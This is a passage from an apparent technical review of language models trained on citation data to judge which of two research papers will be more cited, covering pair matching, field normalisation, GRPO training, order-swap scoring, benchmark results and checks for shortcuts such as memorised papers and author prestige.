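Citation clusters can be much finer. The Leiden Ranking of universities uses about 4,000 (Waltman and van Eck, 2018, *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*). *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (Sjögårde and Didegah, 2021) uses a system that divides 30 million publications from a quarter of a century into about 118,000 topics, or roughly 250 papers per topic. But clusters depend partly on which later papers cited their members, so matching papers by cluster lets information about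 the outcome affect the choice of pairs. Groups can also be too fine. Waltman and van Eck cite a study that found the fields in Microsoft Academic, a former literature database, too specific and incoherent for normalisation.

Matching papers by their embeddings avoids subfield boundaries, since each paper has its own near neighbours. Tong and colleagues used embeddings to build a small test from pairs of papers on closely matched topics. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 between the two abstracts, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. But two abstracts can use similar words about different problems, so anyone using this method would need to read a sample of pairs to choose a sensible cutoff.

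The training pairs in SciJudgeBench only have to share an arXiv subcategory and have similar dates, but the test on 2025 papers is stricter. Authors can list a paper under several categories, and both papers in a test pair must have the same first two in the same order. For example, a paper listed under computational linguistics and then machine learning can't be paired with one that lists them in reverse. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are still "limited in granularity" and say finer clustering may improve the pairs.

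### Popular topics inside a category

One SciJudgeBench pair contains two physics papers from 2015. The first simulates how intense pulses of radiation make irregularly shaped molecules rotate and line up. The second sets out the theory of algorithms that divide a calculation between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. Scientific Judge correctly chose the second. Its stated reasons were that quantum computing had "seen explosive growth since 2015" and that the first paper belonged to a narrow subfield. In another pair, from January 2025, it correctly chose the technical report on the language model Kimi k1.5 over a paper on formally verified trajectory learning, which its output described as a niche area.

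The judge could have made both of these sensible predictions without assessing whether either paper was good for its topic. Suppose half the papers in a category are on a popular topic, and a paper on that topic gets more citations than a paper on any other topic 80% of the time. Half of random pairs contain one paper of each kind. A judge that relies only on topic popularity will get 80% of those pairs right and about half of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 65%. Requiring a wide citation gap probably raises this accuracy further, because mixed pairs tend to have wider gaps.

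Sjögårde and Didegah measured the citation advantage of papers in growing topics in eight disciplines, from education to graphene chemistry. They calculated each topic's growth by dividing its average number of papers per year in 2016–2018 by the average in 2013–2015. They then compared this growth with the citations that the topic's 2015 papers had received by March 2021, controlling for journal impact factor, number of authors and number of references. Papers in fast-growing topics had a citation advantage in all eight disciplines.

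This seems to contradict Althouse and colleagues, who found that growth explains almost none of the difference between fields. The likely reason is that whole fields grow at similar rates and topics don't. In the model by Althouse and colleagues, if the number of papers grows by a fraction γ each year, then:

α = (1 + γ)² / (2 + γ)

With no growth, α is 0.5. With 5% growth, which is high for a whole field, α is 0.54, so the average paper gets about 8% more citations. If a topic doubles in size every year, α is 1.33 and the average paper gets 2.7 times as many citations as in a topic that isn't growing, even though reference lists are the same length. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect because it assumes that all citations stay inside the topic.

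Such booms can end quickly. Sjögårde and Didegah give the example of the h-index, a measure of researchers' citations that the physicist Jorge Hirsch introduced in 2005. Its introduction led to rapid growth in papers on the topic and a short-term rise in citations that other researchers have called a bubble. A judge trained during a bubble may keep favoring that topic after the bubble ends. Sjögårde and Didegah also warn that rewarding citations gives researchers a reason to crowd into growing topics, which could make research less diverse.

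### What tight matching removes

Pairing only papers on the same topic would correct for differences in citation rates between fields, but Waltman and van Eck show that the argument for such corrections also applies within each field. Life scientists get more citations than information scientists, so an evaluator corrects for the difference. Within information science, researchers in scientometrics get more than those in library science, so the evaluator corrects for that too. The same argument applies to citation analysis and co-authorship analysis, and then to empirical and theoretical work on citation analysis. If the evaluator never stops correcting, every difference counts as noise and "there is no signal left".

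They conclude that the right level depends on the purpose and that nobody can choose it objectively. For a judge of research, the level determines whether choosing a topic counts as part of the skill, which it surely should in many cases. Working on hybrid quantum algorithms in 2015, before most people were interested, was a good decision, but a judge trained only on pairs of hybrid-algorithm papers can't learn why.

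Good papers are also part of the reason topics grow. Hirsch's paper attracted many citations because it started a topic, and matching it only with other papers on the h-index would mean comparing it with work that exists because of it. A builder who removes the whole advantage of growing topics therefore removes some of the impact that the judge is supposed to recognise. Sjögårde and Didegah's controls can't separate growth caused by fashion from growth caused by a real discovery.

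Tight matching also leaves fewer usable pairs. A topic with 20 papers a year has only 190 possible pairs. If the papers have similar expected citation counts, few pairs will have a wide gap, and chance will decide more of the labels. Tong and colleagues got 245 pairs for their topic-matched test from a pool with 17,660 places for papers, although other requirements, such as using each paper only once, also reduced the number.

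A training set could include both loosely and tightly matched pairs of papers, and the test could report accuracy separately by how similar the two papers are. A judge that is right on 85% of the loosely matched pairs and 55% of the tightly matched ones has mostly learned which topics are popular. One that is right on 75% of both would be more useful to a researcher who has already chosen a topic.

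### The case against field labels

Li and Jacobson did not normalise citations by field when they trained MIRAI, their citation predictor. They argue that the field labels in their data source were too coarse and that a single label often misrepresents interdisciplinary work. With the 1999 averages, a paper with 12 citations that applies new mathematics to developing embryos would score 2.0 if labelled mathematics and 0.3 if labelled developmental biology. MIRAI instead infers information about the field from the title and abstract, which describe the paper's subject more precisely than any label.

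This is a good argument if the aim is to predict citation counts. A model that accounts for how often biologists cite will predict a biology paper's count better, and dividing by a badly chosen field average would only add errors. However, the model's predictions will then reflect differences in citation rates between fields. A funder who sorted proposals by predicted citations would tend to favour biology over mathematics because biologists write longer reference lists. MIRAI's correlation of 0.62 for papers from 2021 may also come partly from recognising fields with high citation rates rather than recognising good papers.

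A developer should be able to keep the advantages of both approaches by training on raw counts, as Li and Jacobson do, and then comparing each paper's predicted count with the average prediction for its few hundred nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The embryo paper's neighbours would include both mathematical and biological work, so nobody would have to choose its field. The developer would still have to choose the number of neighbours, and a small number would remove the effect of topic just as tight matching does.

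### Comparing ideas with the same goal

Kale and colleagues propose matching papers by the problem they try to solve. They criticise Tong and colleagues for training on arbitrary pairs of papers rather than several ideas for the same research goal. In their view, this makes the judge sensitive to surface cues, such as how an abstract phrases its results or whether its topic is popular. For example, an abstract that announces record scores on a famous benchmark might win because of its phrasing or its topic.

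Their own method uses a language model to extract a research goal and a description of the idea from each paper, leaving out the results. The reward model uses both to predict one of five levels of citations per year. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without training on the task. Removing the results is a clear improvement for judging untested ideas, which have no results to describe.

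But each paper supplies only one goal and one idea, so the training data doesn't contain the comparison that Kale and colleagues call for. They also don't normalise citations by subfield, so the model could learn to give high scores to goals involving language models and low scores to goals involving formal logic, whatever the idea. One way to check is to train a second model on the goals alone. If it came close to 48%, the descriptions of the ideas would be adding very little.

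A preference for popular goals does less harm when every candidate has the same goal. If a score is the sum of one part for the goal and one for the idea, the goal adds the same amount to every candidate's score and can't affect their order. But with only five levels, a very popular goal might give every candidate the top score, which would make them impossible to rank.

A more direct method would be to pair papers that actually share a goal. This should be easiest in areas such as machine learning, where many groups work on the same benchmark. A builder could embed the extracted goals, match papers that have nearly identical goals and were published around the same time, and label the more cited solution as preferred. This would yield far fewer pairs than SciJudgeBench has, and luck and publicity would still affect the labels, but the popularity of the problem would have little influence.

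### Which matching suits which use

To rank papers within a subfield, for example for a weekly reading list, a builder should match papers on the narrowest category that still gives enough pairs. Raw citation counts are fine because both papers in a pair have the same field average. If readers want to know which topics are gaining attention, ordinary arXiv subcategories may be narrow enough. If they already follow one topic, the builder should also require a minimum embedding similarity between paired papers.

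Choosing between solutions to the same problem requires pairs of papers with the same goal, with results removed from the descriptions if the solutions are still only proposals. A judge trained on SciJudgeBench can serve as a rough substitute, but its accuracy on loosely matched papers is a poor guide to how well it will choose between such solutions.

Allocating effort between fields is the hardest case. Raw counts favour fields with long reference lists and good database coverage. Normalised counts treat the average paper in every field as equally valuable, but the relative value of fields is what a funder needs to know. Radicchi and colleagues calculate that an aerospace paper with 20 citations has a normalised score of about 3.5, while a developmental biology paper with 100 has about 2.6, but they stress that this doesn't make the aerospace paper more important. A judge trained only on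 pairs from the same subcategory has no training examples that compare fields. A funder would do better to divide the budget between fields on other grounds, such as expected benefits to health or the cost of experiments, and use the judge only to rank proposals within each field.

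## Training the model and measuring its accuracy

Developers can use citation data to train a language model to predict a paper's citation count, to give each paper a score used only for ranking, or to write an argument that ends in a verdict. Scientific Judge does the third, which takes the most compute to run, and nobody has shown that it is the most accurate.

### Predicting the count directly

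A model can learn to predict citation counts from individual papers instead of pairs. In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) collected more than 900,000 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2024 and trained language models to predict each paper's average citations per month from its full text. They added a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a paper into a single number. They first trained only this layer, then fine-tuned the language model along with it.

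The model predicts the logarithm of a paper's monthly citation rate, so predicting 10 citations for a paper that gets 20 is as large an error as predicting 100 for a paper that gets 200.

Hull and Bihlo trained their best model, which has about 15 billion parameters, on roughly 144,000 of the papers. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the real rates. Hull and Bihlo call this a 27-point improvement on earlier systems, but those systems had ranked different papers. Because they chose the test papers at random, the test covers the same years as the training data. The text also included details such as the journal's name where available. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the model recognising a paper's age or journal.

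### Learning a score from pairs

A model can also learn to score papers from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with regression on the same papers. It trains a small network to turn an embedding of each paper's title and abstract into a score. One version was trained to predict log citations per month, and the other was trained only to predict which paper in each pair had the higher rate.

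For papers in computational linguistics, the rank correlation with real citation rates was 0.481 for the version trained on pairs and 0.498 for the regression version. The two are effectively tied, because the first figure varied by about 0.026 between training runs. They were also almost equal on papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, at 0.433 and 0.443. On papers from NeurIPS, a similar conference, the version trained on pairs did much better, at 0.322 against 0.199.

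The version trained on pairs picked the more cited of two computational linguistics papers 66.5% of the time. Adding the rest of the paper or its references raised accuracy only slightly. When Hoepner and colleagues replaced the title and abstract with a short statement of the paper's research hypothesis, accuracy fell to 61.5%. They think this is because abstracts report results, and impressive results attract citations.

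Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, explain mathematically why neither method always wins. They study rewards of the form:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

For citations, r(x, a) would be the log citation count of paper *a* in group *x*, such as one subfield in one month. The term b(x) is the general level of citations in the group, and f(x, a) is what the paper adds. Suppose two astronomy papers have 40 and 20 citations, and two mathematics papers have 10 and 5. A regression model has to learn that astronomy papers get about four times as many citations as mathematics papers. But the difference between the two log counts in each field is 0.69, because b(x) cancels out.

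If a model can't represent b(x) accurately, regression can distort its ranking of papers within a group. Training on differences avoids this, but each count is partly luck, and the difference between two counts includes the luck of both papers. Lee and colleagues show that, for linear models, training on differences can therefore do worse when b(x) causes little distortion. An abstract usually reveals its field, so a language model can probably learn most of b(x), which may be why Hoepner and colleagues often found so little difference between the two methods. However, the proofs assume that the model is trained on the size of each difference, and a preference pair records only which paper has the higher count.

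This approach is practical because the model trains on pairs but can score papers one at a time. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *NAIPv2*, built such a scorer from 24,276 ICLR submissions. They used reviewers' scores instead of citations, and paired only submissions from the same year and topic cluster. Training started mostly with pairs whose scores were far apart and gradually added closer ones. On submissions from 2025, the model scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 78.2% of the time. Training on 10,000 pairs took about an hour on four graphics processors.

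A scorer of this kind needs 1,000 runs to rank 1,000 papers. A judge that compares two papers at a time would need 499,500 comparisons to cover every pair, or 999,000 to cover each pair in both orders. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 2% of the possible comparisons were enough for a reliable ranking. That would still be up to about 10,000 comparisons, and a judge like Scientific Judge would write several paragraphs of reasoning for each.

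### Rewarding a written verdict

Nobody has written example explanations of why one paper in each of the 720,341 training pairs got more citations than the other, so Tong and colleagues let the model write its own. They use GRPO to reward the model when the letter it gives as its final answer is correct.

For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each with its own reasoning. Answer *i* receives a reward r_i of 1 if its letter matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse the answer did than the others in its group:

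A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

This number is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73.

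| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the pair. Easy pairs therefore soon stop contributing to training. A model that picks the right paper in a pair 95% of the time will get all eight answers right in about 66% of attempts, compared with 10% for a model that is right 75% of the time.

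This also affects how much damage a wrong label does. If the label wrongly favours paper B and the model chooses A all eight times, the pair does no damage. But if the model chooses A seven times and B once, its one answer for B gets a very large advantage of +2.65.

Two safeguards limit how far each update can move the model. Write ρ_i for the probability of answer *i* under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average over the eight answers of:

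min( ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 0.8, 1.25) × A_i )

minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The clip function replaces values below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.25 with 1.25. Once a good answer has become 25% more likely than it was, making it more likely still earns nothing extra, and the same goes for a bad answer that has become 20% less likely. These limits seem to have protected the model's other skills. On five general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed by at most 0.6 percentage points and the 30-billion-parameter one by at most 1.5.

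The reward depends only on whether the letter is correct, so a right answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is good or poor. The reward also doesn't train the model to express doubt. If papers like A beat papers like B 65% of the time, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing A every time. The share of A answers when the model is asked the same question 100 times would therefore not be a reliable estimate of the probability that A wins.

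*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) also describes a judge trained with a version of GRPO, using pairs of papers labelled by average review score. Its developers first fine-tuned it on example arguments from another language model so that it could already compare papers when reinforcement learning began. Tong and colleagues instead start reinforcement learning directly from general-purpose chat models.

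It is unclear how much the written reasoning helps, because Tong and colleagues compare Scientific Judge with untrained models but not with a simple scorer trained on the same pairs. Hull and Bihlo found that models already tuned for reasoning were slightly worse starting points for predicting citation rates than the original versions, though their models output a number without writing any reasoning first.

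### Testing each pair in both orders

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues test the judge on every pair in both orders. A judge's order-swap accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains that ordinary pairwise accuracy uses one verdict per pair, so guessing scores 50%. Order-swap accuracy is stricter because the model must be right in both orders. A model that guesses independently each time has a 50% chance of being right in each order, so it scores 25%. A model that always answers "A" is right in only one order, so it scores 0%. A model that arbitrarily picks one paper from each pair and sticks with it in both orders still scores 50%.

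The smallest model Tong and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. This twelvefold rise overstates how much better it became at judging research. Its initial score was far below the 25% expected from independent guessing, so the untrained model was probably choosing by position most of the time. If it did so on 89% of pairs and made an arbitrary but consistent choice on the rest, it would score about 5.5%, even though its ordinary accuracy would be 50%. Some of its answers may also have been unreadable, since the same model scored only 6.4% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives about 10%.

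Order-swap accuracy, the share *s* of pairs the model gets right in both orders, limits how high or low its ordinary accuracy can be. Ordinary accuracy is lowest, at *s*, if the model gets all the other pairs wrong in both orders, and highest, at (1 + s)/2, if it gets them all right in one order. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore has an ordinary accuracy between 62% and 81%, up from at most 53% before training. It did learn something about citations, but the jump of nearly 57 points in order-swap accuracy greatly exaggerates how much.

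This scoring measures the effect of position but doesn't remove it. A user could remove much of it by asking the model about each pair in both orders and counting the result as a tie if the answers disagree, much as Collison and colleagues vary the order of the references in Crystal.

### Scientific Judge's main results

The main test has 1,000 pairs, each with a wide citation gap. Training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 58.1% to 77.3% and the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. The table gives order-swap accuracy by field, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, for comparison.

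| Field | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Scientific Judge (Qwen3-4B) | Qwen3-30B, untrained | Scientific Judge (Qwen3-30B) | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 58.1% | 78.6% | 73.4% | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | 71.1% | 82.8% | 79.9% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Physics | 51.8% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Other fields | 55.8% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| Overall | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% | 81.6% |

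Three other general-purpose models scored lower overall than GPT-5.4: MiniMax-M3 Thinking (78.5%), GLM-5.1 Thinking (76.4%) and DeepSeek-v3.2 Thinking (68.7%). However, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1 also beat Scientific Judge in computer science.

The 30-billion-parameter model got 130 more pairs right after training than before, far more than chance could explain, and it improved in every field.

Scientific Judge's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is much weaker evidence, because it is 11 pairs out of 1,000, or 1.1 points. With a test of this size, chance typically moves a score near 82% up or down by about 1.2 points. The lead could also disappear under a different scoring rule, since ordinary accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 91% for Scientific Judge and from 82% to 91% for GPT-5.4.

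The overall ranking also depends on the mix of fields. GPT-5.4 leads by four points in computer science, while Scientific Judge leads by about four in physics and five in mathematics. The percentages imply that the test contains 248 computer science pairs and 340 physics pairs. GPT-5.4 would probably come first on a test that was mostly computer science. Each of these leads is only 10 to 13 pairs, so they could also be partly luck.

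Still, a small open model that matches a much more expensive general one is useful, especially for jobs that need hundreds of thousands of comparisons. General models have this skill too, since GPT-5.4 did almost as well with no training on the task. A newer general model might well do better than both.

No judge could be expected to score 100%, because some labels are wrong even in pairs with a wide gap. Nobody has measured how many wrong labels the test contains, so it is unclear how far accuracy could rise above 82.7%.

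### More data and larger models

Tong and colleagues trained eight models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows their overall order-swap accuracy on the main test before training, after training on all fields and after training on computer science alone. The last column shows how the models trained on all fields did on papers from 2025.

| Model | Untrained | All fields | Computer science only | All fields, 2025 papers |
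|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% | 55.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 72.8% | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 68.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 55.5% | 58.7% |

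Larger Qwen2.5 models make better judges, but each step up in size adds less. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters adds 10.9 points of accuracy, and going from 14 to 32 billion adds 1.6. The choice of starting model can matter more than size. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored four points below the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model slightly beat the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

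Accuracy also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs adds about as much accuracy as going from 100,000 to 200,000, so each further point needs more data than the one before. This pattern can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and wrong labels lower the practical limit.

Hull and Bihlo found similar trends for predicting citation rates. They used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks. Using 16 times as much data raised the correlation from 0.430 to 0.721 for their smallest model, but only from 0.752 to 0.844 for their largest. They fitted a curve to these results and extrapolated it to 0.94 for a model with 288 billion active parameters trained on all their papers. This is far beyond the range of their experiments, which stopped at about 15 billion parameters,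 and the curve doesn't account for how much of a paper's success is luck.

### Papers from 2025

A judge is most useful for new papers, so Tong and colleagues tested their models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than any of the training papers. After training, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 83.1%, up from 71.7%, and the 4-billion-parameter one scored 80.9%, up from 64.7%. Both scored at least as high as they had on the main test.

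The 2025 pairs may be easier for these models, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter model also scored 6.6 points higher on them than on the main test. The trained models' higher scores on the 2025 pairs therefore don't show that they judge new papers better than old ones. The fair comparison is between the trained and untrained versions on the same pairs, and there the trained versions score clearly higher.

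Four of the five older Qwen2.5 models did worse on the new papers than on the main test, while the smallest did better. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 73.9%. In computer science it fell from 82.7% to 70.7%, but in physics only from 79.4% to 77.7%, although the minimum citation gap in these two fields was the same in both tests. A likely reason is that Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so its training data doesn't cover the topics that became popular in computer science in 2025. Popular topics in physics probably change more slowly. The Qwen3 models came out in mid-2025 and did almost as well on papers published after that.

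ForeCite's accuracy also fell over time. Hull and Bihlo trained their smallest model on papers from before 2023 and tested it on later ones. The correlation was 0.713 for the first month of new papers, 0.631 for the first two months, and 0.511 for everything up to April 2025. Part of this decline may have occurred because the newest papers had only a few months to collect citations, so their citation rates are mostly luck. But the decline is consistent with the Qwen2.5 results, and anyone using such a judge in a fast-moving field should probably replace it every year or so.

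### Fields missing from the training data

Tong and colleagues trained separate models on computer science papers alone to test whether a judge learns only which topics are popular in each field. If so, training on one field should help little in others. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy across all fields rose from 69.7% to 76.4%.

That total includes computer science. In the other fields, the model got about 74% of pairs right, compared with 68% before training and 82% after training on every field. So training on computer science pairs gave roughly two-fifths of the improvement in those fields that training on the full dataset did. In physics alone, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, while the model trained on all fields reached 81.2%. Some of what the model learns about citations seems to apply across fields, but more than half of the gain depended on seeing papers from the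 fields being tested.

The two largest Qwen2.5 models don't fit this pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% in physics when trained only on computer science and 79.4% when also trained on nearly 600,000 physics pairs. It is unclear why physics pairs helped so little here when they helped another model of similar size so much. Perhaps the Qwen2.5 models mainly learned to answer consistently and to use information from their earlier training, and computer science pairs were enough for that. Tong and colleagues don't explain the difference, and repeating the training runs would help show whether it is real.

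They also used 160 pairs of papers from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, to test the judges trained on all fields. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 70.6%, up from 65.0%, and the 4-billion-parameter one scored 56.3%, up from 53.1%. These gains of nine and five pairs are too small to rule out luck. The scores are also low for such an easy test, in which one paper in each pair had at least four times as many citations as the other, a much wider gap than the main test requires.

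The training data includes arXiv's quantitative biology papers, so Tong and colleagues aren't quite right to describe biology as entirely absent from it. But most work in biology is experimental, and very little of it appears on arXiv. On this evidence, a biologist should not rely on Scientific Judge without first training it on biology papers.

### Other tests of citation prediction

Two benchmarks from 2026 test citation prediction in other ways. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the model four papers from the same 2025 computational linguistics conference, including the authors' names. The model has to pick the most cited paper in 200 questions and rank all four by citations in another 200. In a further 200, it has to place papers in one of four ranges: 0–10, 10–50, 50–200, or over 200 citations. The correct answers come from Google Scholar counts in November 2025,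 only months after publication.

Some models answered immediately. Others worked as agents that could search and analyse a fixed collection of earlier papers with their citation counts, but had no internet access. The agents did about 10 percentage points better on the citation questions on average, although Ye and colleagues report that they often used ten to a hundred times as much text. This suggests that looking up how often similar papers were cited could make a judge more accurate. Scientific Judge is given only the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

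In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) predict how many citations an AI paper will receive in its first 12 months. They trained on papers posted from October 2023 to September 2024 and tested on papers from the following year. A standard statistical model using only the title and abstract reached a rank correlation of 0.46. Adding the text of important references and the authors' earlier papers raised it to 0.50, and adding numerical data such as the authors' past citation counts raised it to 0.51. An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own prediction methods reached 0.53, but its predictions were still off by an average of 4.31 citations, while the average test paper received 5.77.

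A rank correlation of 0.53 means choosing the more cited paper in about 68% of random pairs, by the rough conversion used earlier for MIRAI. The same conversion gives 67% for the scorer that Hoepner and colleagues trained on pairs, close to the 66.5% they measured. Scientific Judge scored 83% on pairs with a wide citation gap, which are much easier, so its score does not show that it is far better than the system that Ajith and colleagues tested.

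Suppose a judge's scores have a rank correlation of 0.53 with citations, and log citation counts follow a bell curve with about the spread Radicchi and colleagues found within a field. The table shows how often the judge would be right if the test kept only pairs in which one paper has several times as many citations as the other.

| Minimum ratio of citations | Accuracy of the same judge |
|---|---|
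| None | 68% |
| 2 to 1 | 75% |
| 3 to 1 | 79% |
| 5 to 1 | 83% |

In each pair in the main SciJudgeBench test, one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more, so many pairs have a ratio much higher than 2 to 1. These large gaps make the test easier than one on random pairs. It is also harder in two ways, because both papers come from the same subcategory and period, and the judge has to pick the right paper in both presentation orders. Nobody knows how much the large gaps raise the score or how much the other two differences lower it.

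The score a model would get by guessing also varies between tests. It is 50% for ordinary pairs, 25% for pairs in both orders, 25% for choosing one paper from four, and about 4% (1 in 24) for putting four papers in exactly the right order. A model could therefore score 60% on one of these tests and 30% on another without being any worse at the second.

The only safe way to compare two judges is to run them on the same pairs with the same scoring. Tong and colleagues' 904 pairs from 2025 would be a good place to start. A simple scorer gives a paper the same score whether it comes first or second in the pair, so order-swap scoring doesn't lower its accuracy unless there are ties. If a scorer trained on the same 720,341 pairs came close to 83% accuracy, most users would have little reason to use a judge that writes arguments.

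## Checking what the model relies on

A judge can pick the more cited paper for reasons that won't help with new research. Suppose a judge recognises the winner as a famous paper in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right 70% of the time, but only half the time on papers too new to be famous. A judge that learned to tell strong abstracts from weak ones could also score 70%, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

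Scientific Judge's written explanations don't establish what it relies on. It is rewarded only for its final letter, so it could write about a method's lasting value while responding mostly to the name of a popular technology. A better check is to remove or hold constant one possible shortcut at a time and see whether accuracy changes.

| Possible shortcut | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Remembering that a paper became famous | Use only papers newer than the base model |
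| Guessing the authors' standing | Pair papers by the same researcher, or add a famous laboratory's name to the less cited paper |
| Following topic fashion | Pair papers on nearly the same topic |
| Favouring surveys | Pair surveys with research papers that have equally many citations |
| Responding to style or length | Rewrite both abstracts in the same style and at the same length |

Some of these shortcuts, such as how fashionable a topic is, predict citations, so a tool for forecasting citations should take them into account. They become a problem when someone uses the judge to choose between ideas on their merits.

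### Memory of famous papers

Developers start from a base model, a general-purpose language model already trained on an enormous collection of text. That text may include the test papers, later papers that cite them, and blog posts about them. Keeping test papers out of the citation training data does not remove this earlier exposure. To avoid it, both papers in each test pair have to be newer than the base model.

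Companies often don't disclose when a model's original training data ends. Tong and colleagues therefore use the model's public release date, since the data must end before then. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models came out in 2024, so all 904 test pairs from 2025 are new to them. The two Qwen3 models came out on 30 July and 6 August 2025, so only the 194 pairs from September to December are certain to be new to them.

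On these 194 pairs, training raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 81.4% and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 68.6% to 80.4%. Each model got 23 more pairs right, which is more than chance would normally produce. Memorization of the test papers can't explain this improvement, because those papers could not have been in the base models' training data.

The trained 30-billion-parameter model had scored slightly higher, 83.4%, on pairs from January to July 2025. The two-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about memory in general, because Qwen3's training data may have ended months before its release, and papers from early 2025 had little time to become famous.

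Memory could matter more on the main test, where every paper predates Qwen3 and some are many years old. Part of Scientific Judge's 82.7% there may come from recognising well-known papers. GPT-5.4's score may also benefit from this, since it has probably memorised more papers than a small open model. Tong and colleagues give no score for GPT-5.4 on the 2025 papers, so it is unclear how the two models would compare on papers neither had seen.

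Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, tested how closely a model's memory of a paper tracks the paper's citation count. They gave 17 language models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The rank correlation between each paper's median score across the models and its citation count in May 2026 was 0.15. By the rough conversion used earlier for MIRAI, the better-remembered of two random papers would also be the more cited about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

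Some models did much better on the 2024 papers. The correlation was 0.40 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.42 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, both of which Tong and colleagues used as base models. Such a correlation would give about 64% accuracy. Both correlations are probably too high, because these two models stood out among ten and there were only 134 papers from 2024.

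Most of the 2024 papers had two citations or fewer when the models' training data ended. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models had picked up traces of early attention, such as blog posts and discussions, rather than simply memorising citation counts. This is plausible, but the questions may not measure memory well. The example title question includes the paper's title. In the author questions, the wrong options are prominent researchers in the same field. A model that remembered no papers but always picked the most prominent name would do better on papers by prominent researchers, which also tend to get more citations.

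A developer could still check a test set with better questions of this kind. Before running the judge, they would show the base model each abstract without its title and ask who wrote it and where it appeared. If the judge is right on 90% of pairs that include a paper the base model recognised and 65% of the others, much of its accuracy probably depends on memory.

A weaker version of the date rule requires only one paper in each pair to be new. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used it to test a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained to predict which of two AI methods would do better in experiments. Under this rule, the model might recognise the older method, infer that the unfamiliar one is newer, and pick it because newer methods usually win. They checked for this by comparing its accuracy on pairs where the newer method won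 and pairs where the older one won, and found little difference. They also tested the system on 35 ideas from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. It was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 77% on the main test, but the drop is hard to interpret with so few ideas.

### The authors' standing

Scientific Judge's input contains no author names, but an abstract can still reveal a well-known group, and the base model may have memorized who wrote the paper. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the author questions separated highly cited papers from the rest better than the other three types did, so it is worth checking whether Scientific Judge relies on memorized authorship.

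The most direct check is to change a paper's author but not its text. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models act as journal editors and reviewers, and randomly assigned author identities to the same manuscripts. Showing the identities cut recommendations to reject by about a quarter of the average rejection rate, so a rate of 40%, for example, would fall to about 30%. Papers assigned to less prestigious institutions got lower quality scores in every field. Because the text was identical, the difference had to come from the names and affiliations.

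Those models had no citation training, and such training could make the effect stronger or weaker. Anyone planning to show a citation-trained judge full papers, including the author names on the first page, should run this experiment first.

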